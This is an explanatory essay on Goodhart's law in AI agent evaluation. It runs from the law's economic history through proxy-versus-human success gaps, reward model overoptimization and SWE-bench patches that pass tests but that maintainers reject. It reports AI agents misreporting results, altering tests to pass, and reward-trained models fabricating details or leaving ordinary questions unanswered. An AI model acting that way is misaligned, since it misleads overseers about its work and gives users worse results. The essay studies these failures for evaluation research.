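# Goodhart's law in evaluation: when claimed task success differs from independent human judgement

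## What counts as success and who decides

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the observation in 1975 about money supply statistics. Others have since applied it to school tests, hospital statistics and evaluations of AI systems, including agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a terminal, a browser or a database.

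The *target* of an agent's evaluation is whether it did the task as the person who set it wanted. Checking this directly takes a competent person's time, often a lot of it, so evaluators usually record a *proxy* that is easier to obtain, such as a passed test, another model's verdict, or the agent's own statement that it has finished. An agent can satisfy the proxy without doing the task, or do the task and fail the proxy.

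### Where the law comes from

Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England when he made the remark. Goodhart (1997) recounts in *Whither Now?* that the Bank asked him to find out whether the demand for money in Britain was predictable. The estimates showed that the amount of money people held depended on incomes and interest rates in a fairly stable way. The Bank used this as one argument for dropping its direct controls on bank lending and relying on interest rates instead, and the new system began in 1971. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of the 1975 conference paper, calls the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy". Bank lending and broad money (a wide count that includes interest-bearing deposits) grew far faster than the estimated equation predicted, and the equation broke down within a couple of years.

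Goodhart explained that the new rules had encouraged banks to compete for deposits. They offered such high rates that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed, which raised the measured money supply but had little other effect. Similar equations broke down in most developed countries in those years. Goodhart was struck that the worst breakdown almost always affected the measure of money that the central bank had chosen to watch.

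In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account of the phrase, Goodhart gives the wording he used in Sydney in 1975: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway line, based on only limited observations. Steele (1999) points out in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the regularity can be genuine and still depend on the institutions operating when the data were collected.

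The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the version of Goodhart's law that most people now quote, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (Her "target" is a number to hit, which evaluators call the proxy.) One of her examples was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes students less and less as everyone comes to expect one. Her version is easier to remember than Goodhart's, but it turns a tendency into a flat rule and drops the relation between two quantities. Goodhart's 1975 wording is more useful for evaluating agents because it suggests checking whether the proxy tracked the evaluation's target before anyone optimized the proxy, and whether it still does.

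In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976), the American psychologist Donald Campbell came to a parallel law from the study of social programmes. He had presented a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974, the year before the Sydney conference. In the full passage, reprinted in Campbell (2011), he claims that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more "corruption pressures" bear on it and the more likely it becomes to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it should monitor.

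Campbell's clearest case comes from Texarkana, where contractors taught struggling schoolchildren for a fee that depended on each child's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to specific items on the final test, so the scores no longer showed what the children knew, and the teaching itself got worse. Campbell thought the same kind of test might be a good indicator under ordinary teaching. He also noted that people trusted the census in Chicago more than the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate precautions and the census had few. He thought this was because votes had long decided jobs, money and power, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions. He conceded that most of his evidence was anecdotal.

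### One refund, four verdicts

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to cancel a customer's order and refund $50. The customer paid by card. The agent calls the shop's cancellation tool and then its refund tool, and both return a success code. But the agent leaves the refund tool's "destination" field empty, so the tool defaults to "store credit".

An agent ends its run by telling a customer, "I've cancelled your order and refunded your $50." By the agent's own account, the run succeeded. An automated check passes the run after finding an order with the status "cancelled" and a $50 refund record in the shop's database. A *model judge*, a language model that an evaluator asks to decide whether another model's work succeeded, then reads the *transcript*, the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. It finds two calls and two success codes, so it also passes the run.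 A human reviewer opens the customer's account and sees $50 of store credit but no pending refund to the card. The reviewer fails the run because the customer wanted the money back.

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the *outcome*, the final state of the environment. For example, when an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Even checking the database may not show whether the task succeeded, since in the refund example the shop's database does contain a refund.

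Small changes to the story rearrange the verdicts:

| What happened | Closing message | Database check | Model judge | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The $50 went to store credit | success | success | success | failure |
| The refund call returned an error and the agent announced a refund anyway | success | failure | failure | failure |
| The customer had paid $30 by card and $20 by gift card, and the agent refunded each part | success | failure | success | success |
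| The refund call timed out, the agent reported that it could not confirm the refund, and the payment went through a minute later | failure | success | failure | success |

Any two columns disagree somewhere:

- The closing message and the database check disagree on everything except the store-credit run.
- The closing message and the model judge disagree only where the refund call returned an error, which the judge noticed and the agent passed over.
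- The closing message and the person disagree on everything except the split refund.
- The database check and the model judge disagree on the split refund, because the check looks for a single record of $50, and on the late payment, which arrived after the transcript ended.
- The database check and the person disagree on the store credit and, again, on the split refund.
- The model judge and the person disagree on the store credit and the late payment. In both cases the transcript lacks the fact that settles the matter.

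### Counting the disagreements

The *gap* is the success rate according to the proxy minus the success rate according to independent judges, in percentage points. In the table above, the database check and the person each pass two of the four runs, so the gap is zero. But they have only one passing run in common, and the check is wrong about half the runs.

It therefore helps to count the two kinds of error separately. A *false positive* is an attempt that the proxy counts as a success and the independent judge does not. A *false negative* is the reverse. Here are invented counts for 100 runs of the refund task, with the database check as the proxy:

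| | Judge: success | Judge: failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Check: success** | 70 (true positives) | 12 (false positives) |
| **Check: failure** | 4 (false negatives) | 14 (true negatives) |

The check passes 82 runs and the judge passes 74, so the gap is 8 points. The 70 runs that both pass cancel out in the subtraction, which leaves

gap = (false positives − false negatives) / all runs = (12 − 4) / 100.

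If there were 12 false negatives instead of 4, they would cancel out the 12 false positives, and the claimed success rate would equal the human-judged rate even though 24 of every 100 verdicts were wrong. A small gap between the two rates means the claimed rate is close to the human one overall, but the verdict on a particular run may still be wrong.

The same 12 false positives also give different percentages depending on the denominator. They are 12% of all runs, about 15% of the 82 runs that passed, and 46% of the 26 runs that the judge failed. The second figure helps in deciding whether to trust a pass, and the third shows how well the check catches bad work. Statisticians use the term "false positive rate" only for the third, but not everyone does, so it is worth checking the denominator each time.

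Some detectors score each run by how suspicious it looks. The usual measure of their quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad run above a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.0.

### What makes a judge independent

So far, the person who opens the account has decided whether the task succeeded. That person should be an *independent judge*, meaning a competent person who did not produce the work, gains nothing if it passes, and checks the work itself as well as the report on it. For the refund, this excludes the engineer who built the agent and a support manager whose bonus depends on closed tickets. It also excludes a disinterested colleague who reads only the closing message, because that colleague's verdict would just repeat the agent's. Someone who doesn't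 know the shop's systems isn't competent to judge, because they might mistake the store-credit balance for a finished refund.

The people running the evaluation can also have a stake in the result. In *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart remarks that authorities who have set a target often want to show that they met it, and may hold back when they notice someone manipulating the result. A company that advertises its agent's success rate is in a similar position. Campbell notes that it took an "outside evaluator" to uncover the problem in Texarkana. In a later experiment of the same kind, the Seattle teachers' union acted as watchdog. The union had no interest in the contractors succeeding, but it presumably had its own opinion of outside contractors and may have wanted them to fail.

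A second check adds information only to the extent that it can be wrong for different reasons from the first. The database check and the model judge both wrongly passed the store-credit run because both relied on what the refund tool had recorded. Their agreement was therefore weaker evidence than two independent passes would have been.

Even when a judge meets every condition, their verdict is only evidence about the target, and it can be misleading. The reviewer checks the account on one day, and the refund may bounce two days later. The instruction may also be unclear. If the order came to $54 with shipping, the customer may have wanted $50 back or the full amount. Anthropic lists "gold standard quality" among the strengths of human graders, and also advises writing tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Many real tasks don't meet that standard, and reviewers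 are not perfectly consistent.

Sometimes it isn't clear whose wishes count. Anthropic describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 was given a test problem about booking a flight and found a loophole in the booking policy. The evaluation as written counted this as a failure, but Anthropic thinks the model found a better solution for the user. That seems right for the user, though an airline that had written such a policy might well call it a failure.

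### Why a proxy and a judge disagree

When a run passes the database check but the reviewer fails it, at least three things could have gone wrong, and each needs a different fix.

The proxy may omit something that matters. The shop's check doesn't test where the money goes, so it passes every refund issued as store credit. It would have done so on its first day, even with an untuned agent. Adding a test for the destination would fix this particular omission.

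Somebody may also have selected or trained the agent to satisfy the proxy. Suppose the shop tries thirty versions of its agent and keeps whichever passes the database check most often. Card refunds sometimes get stuck at the bank, while store credit goes through every time. Versions that use store credit therefore pass more often, and the shop will probably end up with one of them. Before the selection, the check was a decent guide because 70 of every 82 passes were real. Afterwards, only half of the passes might be real. This can happen without anyone editing the check or any version of the agent intending it.

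The human judge may also be noisy, and random mistakes by reviewers generally don't cancel out. If 90 of 100 runs truly succeeded, a reviewer who errs at random on 5% of runs will, on average, reject 4.5 of the 90 good runs and accept 0.5 of the 10 bad ones. The reviewer's success rate is then 86%, so even a proxy that classifies every run correctly shows a gap of 4 points.

Only selection is Goodhart's law in the strict sense. The relation Goodhart estimated was real, but it broke down when people used it. A check with a missing line was a poor measure from the start, and a reviewer would make mistakes whether or not anyone had optimised for the check. Many people use the name more loosely, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, work from a list of at least four mechanisms.

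A single measurement of the gap, however careful, can't separate these causes. Having a second reviewer judge the same runs gives some idea of the noise. Detecting the effect of selection requires comparing the agent before and after training, or comparing it with another agent that nobody selected on this proxy. If the gap is just as large without selection, the more likely cause is something the proxy left out. The causes also reinforce each other. If the shop's check had covered where the refund went, a search through thirty versions could not have raised the score by favouring store credit.

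## Why selecting for a high score widens the gap

As the shop tries more versions of its agent, it becomes more likely to find one whose score greatly overstates how well it serves customers. How much this matters depends mostly on the kinds of errors in the proxy score.

### Four variants

Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart effects by what breaks the link between the goal and the proxy. They call the four variants regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

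In *regressional* Goodhart, a high score reflects both merit and noise, so selecting the highest score also selects for noise. Suppose the shop runs each of its thirty versions on 100 refund tasks, and every version has a true success rate of 74%. Even if the check scores every run correctly, luck gives each measured rate a standard deviation of about 4.4 points, and the best of the thirty will show about 83% on average. A human reviewing the winner's 100 runs would agree with the 83%, because those runs did succeed. The shop would see the rate drop to about 74% only when it ran the winner on new tasks.

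In *extremal* Goodhart, selecting for a high score leads to cases where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, agents that make more tool calls may succeed more often because they double-check their work. Counting calls might then rank ordinary agents fairly well, but an evaluator who searches for the highest count will find an agent that repeats the same lookup 5,000 times. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two reasons the relation can fail. The evaluator may have fitted too simple a rule to a narrow range of data, or the relation itself may change at the extremes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit.

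*Causal* Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the relation between the measure and the goal. Successful refund runs may tend to end with a detailed closing message, since the agent has details to report. If the shop then instructs its agent to write detailed messages, every run ends with one, and a detailed message is no longer evidence that the refund succeeded. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen even to someone who understands the relation perfectly. Their example is a windmill builder who chooses a site for its wind, then puts up so many windmills that the wind drops.

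*Adversarial* Goodhart involves somebody else with different goals. For example, a vendor who knows which benchmark customers consult can tune its agent to that benchmark. Another example is the cobra effect, named after a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, so people began breeding them. A more recent case is an agent that learns in training to alter the tests it must pass.

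The variants often occur together, and it isn't always obvious which label fits. Store credit raised the pass rate without helping the customer, so it is what Manheim and Garrabrant call an ignored additional cause of the metric. They say selecting on such a metric can worsen either the regressional or the extremal effect. The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy. Running more test tasks reduces the effect of luck in the first example but would do nothing about the agent with 5,000 lookups. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents, adds that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the search gets stronger.

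### What the highest score is worth

We can work out the regressional case exactly. Let V be a candidate's true quality, E the proxy's error and U = V + E the score. Assume that V and E are independent and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero.

To predict V from U, look for a number k that makes the leftover V − kU uncorrelated with U. The covariance between the two is

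Var(V) − k(Var(V) + Var(E)),

which is zero when k = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)). For variables like these, being uncorrelated means being independent, so knowing the score gives no information about the leftover, which averages zero. Therefore

E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)).

If a candidate's score is the sum of its true quality and an error, and both have a variance of 1, its true quality is on average half its score.

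Now take the best of 100 candidates. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51. The scores spread √2 times as widely, so the top score averages 3.55, and the true quality behind it averages 1.77. An evaluator who could select on V directly would get 2.51. Other numbers of candidates give the following averages:

| Candidates | Top score (U) | True quality of the top scorer (V) | Difference | V if selected directly |
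|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

As selection gets stronger, the gap between score and quality grows, but quality also rises. This proxy is worth using at every level of selection, as long as nobody treats the score as the actual quality.

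*Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as apparently the easiest form to beat: "just use Bayes!" Manheim and Garrabrant write that it "cannot be avoided". Both seem right, about different things. An evaluator who knows the variances can halve every score and get an accurate forecast of quality. But halving all the scores doesn't change their order, so the same candidate wins, and the loss of 0.73 against direct selection remains. Recovering it takes a better measurement. (If some candidates' scores are noisier than others', a Bayesian would shrink the noisy ones more, and that can change the winner.)

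### When large errors are common

The even split between quality and error depends on the normal distribution's thin tails. A candidate can score 10 with quality 5 and error 5, or with quality 0 and error 10. When both quantities are normal with variance 1, the first combination is e²⁵, or about 72 billion, times as likely as the second, because one huge deviation is far rarer than two moderate ones. If quality stays normal but the error follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has much thicker tails, the mediocre candidate with an error of 10 is about 20,000 times as likely as the good candidate with an error of 5.

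Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that extreme selection can undo any gain in quality from milder selection. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the error is independent of quality and heavy-tailed in a slightly stricter sense, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail. As the evaluator raises the passing score without limit, the average quality of the candidates above it approaches the average of the whole pool. If the error is independent with tails thinner than any exponential, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of those candidates instead grows without bound.

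Quality may have a thick tail too, and then it matters whether its tail or the error's is thicker. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) covers the case where the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. The proxy and the goal are then negatively correlated among the top scores.

An evaluation that scored agents by the dollars they reported saving might have arbitrarily large errors, since one misplaced decimal point can add any amount. The error in a pass/fail check is never larger than one pass. Kwa and colleagues note that capping a reward prevents the catastrophic case for the same reason, but that it can cause other problems. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss rather than a merely large one.

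### Retrying until something passes

With a pass/fail check, selection usually means letting the agent retry until an attempt passes. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of being right and passing, a 5% chance of being wrong and passing, and an 85% chance of failing the check. After k attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.85ᵏ. No matter which attempt passes first, the chance that it is right is 10/15, or two thirds.

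| Attempts allowed | Pass rate | True success rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0% | 10.0% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 55.6% | 37.1% | 18.5 |
| 10 | 80.3% | 53.5% | 26.8 |
| 20 | 96.1% | 64.1% | 32.0 |
| No limit | 100% | 66.7% | 33.3 |

A third of passes are wrong, whether they come after one attempt or twenty, so the gap between claimed and true success widens only because more tasks end in a pass. More computing power cannot raise true success above 66.7%, but a check with fewer false positives could.

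This calculation assumes every task has the same odds. If some tasks are harder than others, the share of passes that are correct can fall as attempts increase. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 60% chance per attempt of a correct pass and no chance of a wrong one, and half are hard, with a 1% chance of a correct pass and a 4% chance of a wrong one. On the first attempt, 94% of passes are correct. With unlimited attempts, every task passes but only 60% of the passes are correct, because nearly all the later passes come from hard tasks.

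In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found both effects on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They treated the original tests as the check and a much larger hidden set of tests as the truth. On HumanEval, they drew at least 200 solutions per task from each model. Among the solutions that passed the original tests, a larger share were wrong for weaker models. For some of these models, passing solutions were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of retries could have let them catch up. The false positive rate also rose with the number of attempts, as in the mixed example.

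They then added a penalty for wrong solutions that passed the tests. When the penalty was four times the value of a right solution, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with free computing. The mixed example shows why. If every task had the same odds, each pass would have the same expected value, and it would be best either to retry forever or never to start. With a mixture, it is best to retry until the easy tasks are done and then stop. The ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any model, but the exact numbers are specific to 2024 models and to benchmarks with thin tests. A subset of tasks with poor tests caused much of the effect.

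Adding more tests may not help if the new tests share the old ones' mistakes. *Verification Trap* (2026) reports an experiment on programming tasks with false premises, in which a model wrote the tests used to choose among 64 candidate programs. Increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30 hardly changed how often they selected a wrong program on HumanEval+, and reduced it only modestly on MBPP. Another approach, from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), is to leave the check unchanged, measure its errors, and use those measurements to decide how far to rely on it.

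### Optimizing against a learned reward

Training can move a model much further from its ordinary behaviour than retrying can, because training changes the model itself. The best-known measurements of this effect are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), who worked at OpenAI with models of the GPT-3 generation.

Gao and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and developers train a language model to score highly on the reward model. Asking people to judge the answers at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models,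 with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and measured the gold score throughout.

They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes. To measure how far either method had moved the model's output from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of how much likelier the new model makes each output than the old one did. For best-of-n it is about log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward R gained since the start followed these curves:

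- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level about 2.7 times as far out. Once true reward falls below its starting level, the optimized model is worse than the original, even though its proxy score has kept rising.

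Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still fitted up to n = 60,000. This makes it more convincing than a formula fitted only to data they had already seen. The reinforcement learning formula is rougher, and they say it probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved results, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

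Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn in these curves mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the optimized answers no longer resemble the ones the proxy learned from. They give the example of a proxy that learns longer answers are better, which stops being true at some length. Regressional Goodhart with normal errors can't produce the downturn, because in that model quality never falls as the score rises. They thought their models were too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that the curves might not hold for more capable models. The gold model can also differ from what people want, and the experiment doesn't measure that difference.

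*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not fix overoptimization in these methods and may have made it worse. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows overoptimization, but each round helps less than the last. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' earlier prediction that the benefit would be proportional to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

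Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They theorize that the achievable gain grows like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. This resembles picking the best of many normal draws, as in the table of top scores. Taken literally, this means doubling the gain from data requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. The exact curve is uncertain, because a plain logarithm fitted their smallest proxy's results almost as well, but linear growth in M fitted much worse. They tested best-of-n selection and a mathematical stand-in for reinforcement learning, and did not train a language model against the proxies.

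Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* that gold reward stopped rising but did not collapse, while proxy reward kept going up. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no corresponding gain in gold reward. They attribute the plateau to a KL penalty, which subtracts reward as the model moves away from its starting point. In a run with a weaker penalty, gold reward did begin to fall. Gao and colleagues had found that such a penalty acts much like stopping training early. The two results are compatible if the penalty holds the model near the point where gold reward peaks.

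Wang and colleagues also found that two proxies with the same accuracy in predicting held-out preferences (0.798) led to nearly opposite failures when models were trained against them. One, built on Qwen, gave higher rewards to confident detail. The other, built on Llama, tended to reward answers that looked diligent, for instance by listing resources. Models trained against the Qwen proxy made up details about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in 97–100% of test questions, compared with 83–95% before this training. Those trained against the Llama proxy did so in only 17–30%, but they left 67–98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. Models did not become more likely to agree with a user's wrong suggestion under either proxy. Neither proxy penalized such agreement, but neither gave extra reward for it, so an omission in a check seems to do most harm when exploiting it raises the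 score.

However, a KL penalty may not be enough if a proxy's rewards are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in this case, a model can have an enormous average reward while its KL divergence from the starting model is close to zero. For example, if one answer mistakenly earns a reward of one million, a model that gives it once in every 100,000 answers raises its average reward by 10 and otherwise behaves as before. The proof doesn't establish whether training would find such a model.

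Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found none. The highest-reward text from their search of one model was so unnatural that using it 1% of the time would have produced as much KL divergence as picking the best of over a million samples, while raising reward by only 0.026. But light-tailed, independent errors should not cause the downturn that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent, and that the answers a proxy overrates most tend to be bad ones.

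### Why an unhackable proxy is so rare

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) precisely defines a proxy that cannot mislead, however hard anyone optimizes it. The paper calls a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if one possible policy (way of behaving) has a higher expected proxy reward than another but a lower expected true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are *unhackable*. Policies can tie on one reward and differ on the other without making the rewards hackable.

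In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but the owner would rather have two clean rooms. In this example, a proxy that omits rooms is unhackable only if the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single room it rewards.

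The robot in this example either cleans a room or doesn't, but once policies can involve chance, almost no proxy qualifies. Suppose the shop's best agent passes the check on 90% of tasks and truly succeeds on 80%, while a useless agent gets 0% on both. A third agent passes 45% and truly succeeds on 60%. A mixed agent that uses the best agent on a random 60% of tasks and the useless one on the rest would pass 54% and truly succeed on 48%. It would pass the check more often than the third agent but truly succeed less often.

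Such a mixture is impossible only if the third agent's true success rate is exactly 40%, in the same proportion to its pass rate as the best agent's. The same must hold for every other agent, so the check must rank all agents exactly as their true success rates do. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over all policies, including those that involve chance, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. The result still holds when only policies that score close to the best on the proxy are considered.

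For any finite list of policies, at least two of which behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that ranks them slightly differently than the true objective does. The shop's thirty versions are such a list, but nothing guarantees that its database check is an unhackable proxy.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. It counts a policy that scores badly on the proxy but does something very good, even if no training process would find it. They note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. "Hackable" therefore means that optimization could make things worse, however unlikely that is.

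*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser standard. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving, and hacking occurs only if the optimized policy earns less true reward than the base policy. By that standard, neither the plateau that Wang and colleagues found nor the regressional case is hacking. Both still produce a large gap, which matters to anyone who relies on the reported score.

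### When a proxy stays good

Most of these results assume that the proxy stays fixed during selection, and many also assume that its errors are unrelated to quality. The second assumption is more doubtful for agents, because a shortcut such as store credit raises the score while lowering quality.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that quality and error are independent. If the two are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, the average quality of candidates scoring above a high threshold m is about m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). This average rises with m exactly when a + c is positive, meaning that the proxy was positively correlated with quality before selection, so in the normal case a useful proxy stays useful as the threshold rises.

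Yet the correlation between score and quality *among the selected candidates* goes to zero as the threshold rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign Goodhart. An evaluator who examined only the finalists might find no relation between score and quality and wrongly conclude that the proxy was worthless.

Outside the normal case, even a proxy with no average bias can fail. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the score is exact for very good and very bad candidates but noisy for middling ones. If the threshold is high enough, nearly all the candidates above it are middling ones with errors in their favour. An agent evaluation could have the same problem if its check were reliable on finished and untouched tasks but erratic on half-finished ones.

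A check with no false positives is safe under any number of retries. Stroebl and colleagues mention computer proof checkers, which accept only valid proofs. If such a check wrongly rejects some good attempts, the agent can usually try again. Few everyday tasks have a check like that, but evaluators can also limit the selection, for example by trying three versions of an agent instead of thirty. If the errors are normal, independent and as variable as quality, this is a mistake, because it gives up more than half of the expected improvement to shrink a gap that the evaluator could have corrected by halving the scores. If the best of thirty versions outscores the best of three because of store credit, limiting the selection is a good idea. To find out which case applies, evaluators can have people check the winners at several levels of selection and see whether the human-judged success rate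 is still rising.

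## Code that passes its tests but that maintainers would reject

Programming is one of the easiest kinds of agent work to check automatically, because most software projects already have tests. Projects also have *maintainers*, people who know the code and decide which changes to accept, so evaluators can compare test results with maintainers' judgement. When researchers did this for the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, they found that maintainers would have accepted far fewer changes than passed the tests.

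### From a bug report to a verdict

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts from an *issue*, a public report of a bug or missing feature. A programmer later resolved the issue with a *pull request*, a proposed change that maintainers can review and merge into the project. An agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, then submits a *patch*, a set of edits to the code.

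An automated grader applies the patch and runs two sets of unit tests, short programs that run a piece of the code and compare the result with the expected one. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass after a correct fix. The second set contains regression tests, which pass both before and after a correct fix, so a failure shows that the patch has broken something. The agent never sees the tests, and it succeeds only if all of them pass.

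In one problem, Django, a framework for building websites, accepted usernames that ended in a line break. The human fix changed the last symbol in each of the two search patterns that check usernames. A test for the bug could submit such a username and expect an error, and a regression test could check that ordinary usernames still work. An agent that left the patterns alone and added a second username check elsewhere might pass both tests. A maintainer would probably reject that patch, because anyone who later changed the username rules would have to find and edit both checks.

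### Wrong patches that pass

The grader runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break another part of the project and still pass. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reran passing patches from three coding tools against all of the developers' tests. On average, 7.8% of these patches were incorrect, and the tools' success rates fell by 4.5 percentage points. Running all of the tests is an easy fix, since they already exist.

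Other errors show up only with new tests. *UTBoost* (2025) added generated tests, repaired the program that reads the test results, and found 169 patches on SWE-bench Verified that the grader had wrongly passed. The corrections changed 11 of 45 leaderboard rankings and left the top two agents tied at 53.6%.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote tests for code that the old tests had not covered. They then generated plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch those too. The stronger tests rejected about one in five of the previously passing patches from the 30 best agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. Some of the new tests may be too strict, so one in five could be an overestimate.

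### Asking the maintainers

A patch that works may still be hard to read, duplicate code the project already has, or ignore the project's conventions. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, published a study that covered these problems as well.

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 agent-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

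METR uploaded the patches to private copies of the projects in their historical state, and the maintainers reviewed them on GitHub as they would a real pull request. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a reason for each rejection. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch, though some may have guessed from the style. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus for reviews that their peers rated highly, so their pay didn't depend on how many patches they accepted.

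Some of METR's choices favoured the agents. It removed stray debugging files from the patches, and it asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests because nobody had properly prompted the agents to write them. For the main comparison, METR used maintainers' verdicts only on patches that passed the automated grader and assumed that maintainers would reject the rest.

### The golden baseline

Reviewers sometimes reject good work, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR calls this rate the *golden baseline*.

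METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by the 68% baseline. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's attempts, its adjusted score is 34/68 = 50%. The test pass rate needs no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

After this adjustment, the tests' success rate was on average 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' (standard error 2.7), down from 34.9 points. These figures imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers would have accepted about 23%. Dividing 23% by 0.68 raises it to 34%, which narrows the gap to 24 points.

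According to METR's summary, roughly half of passing patches are unfit to merge, even after the adjustment. Based on these averages, the share is closer to 40% after the adjustment and 60% before it. The trade publication LeadDev reports a range of half to two-thirds across models, which matches the unadjusted figure.

The unadjusted gap is the better guide to how often these maintainers would accept a passing patch on first sight. The adjusted gap is better for comparing agents' patches with acceptable human work, but it depends on a baseline from only 47 patches. The 95% confidence interval for that baseline runs from about 55% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty. Dividing by the baseline also assumes that reviewers never accept a bad patch. A later section covers corrections that allow for reviewers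 both accepting bad patches and rejecting good ones.

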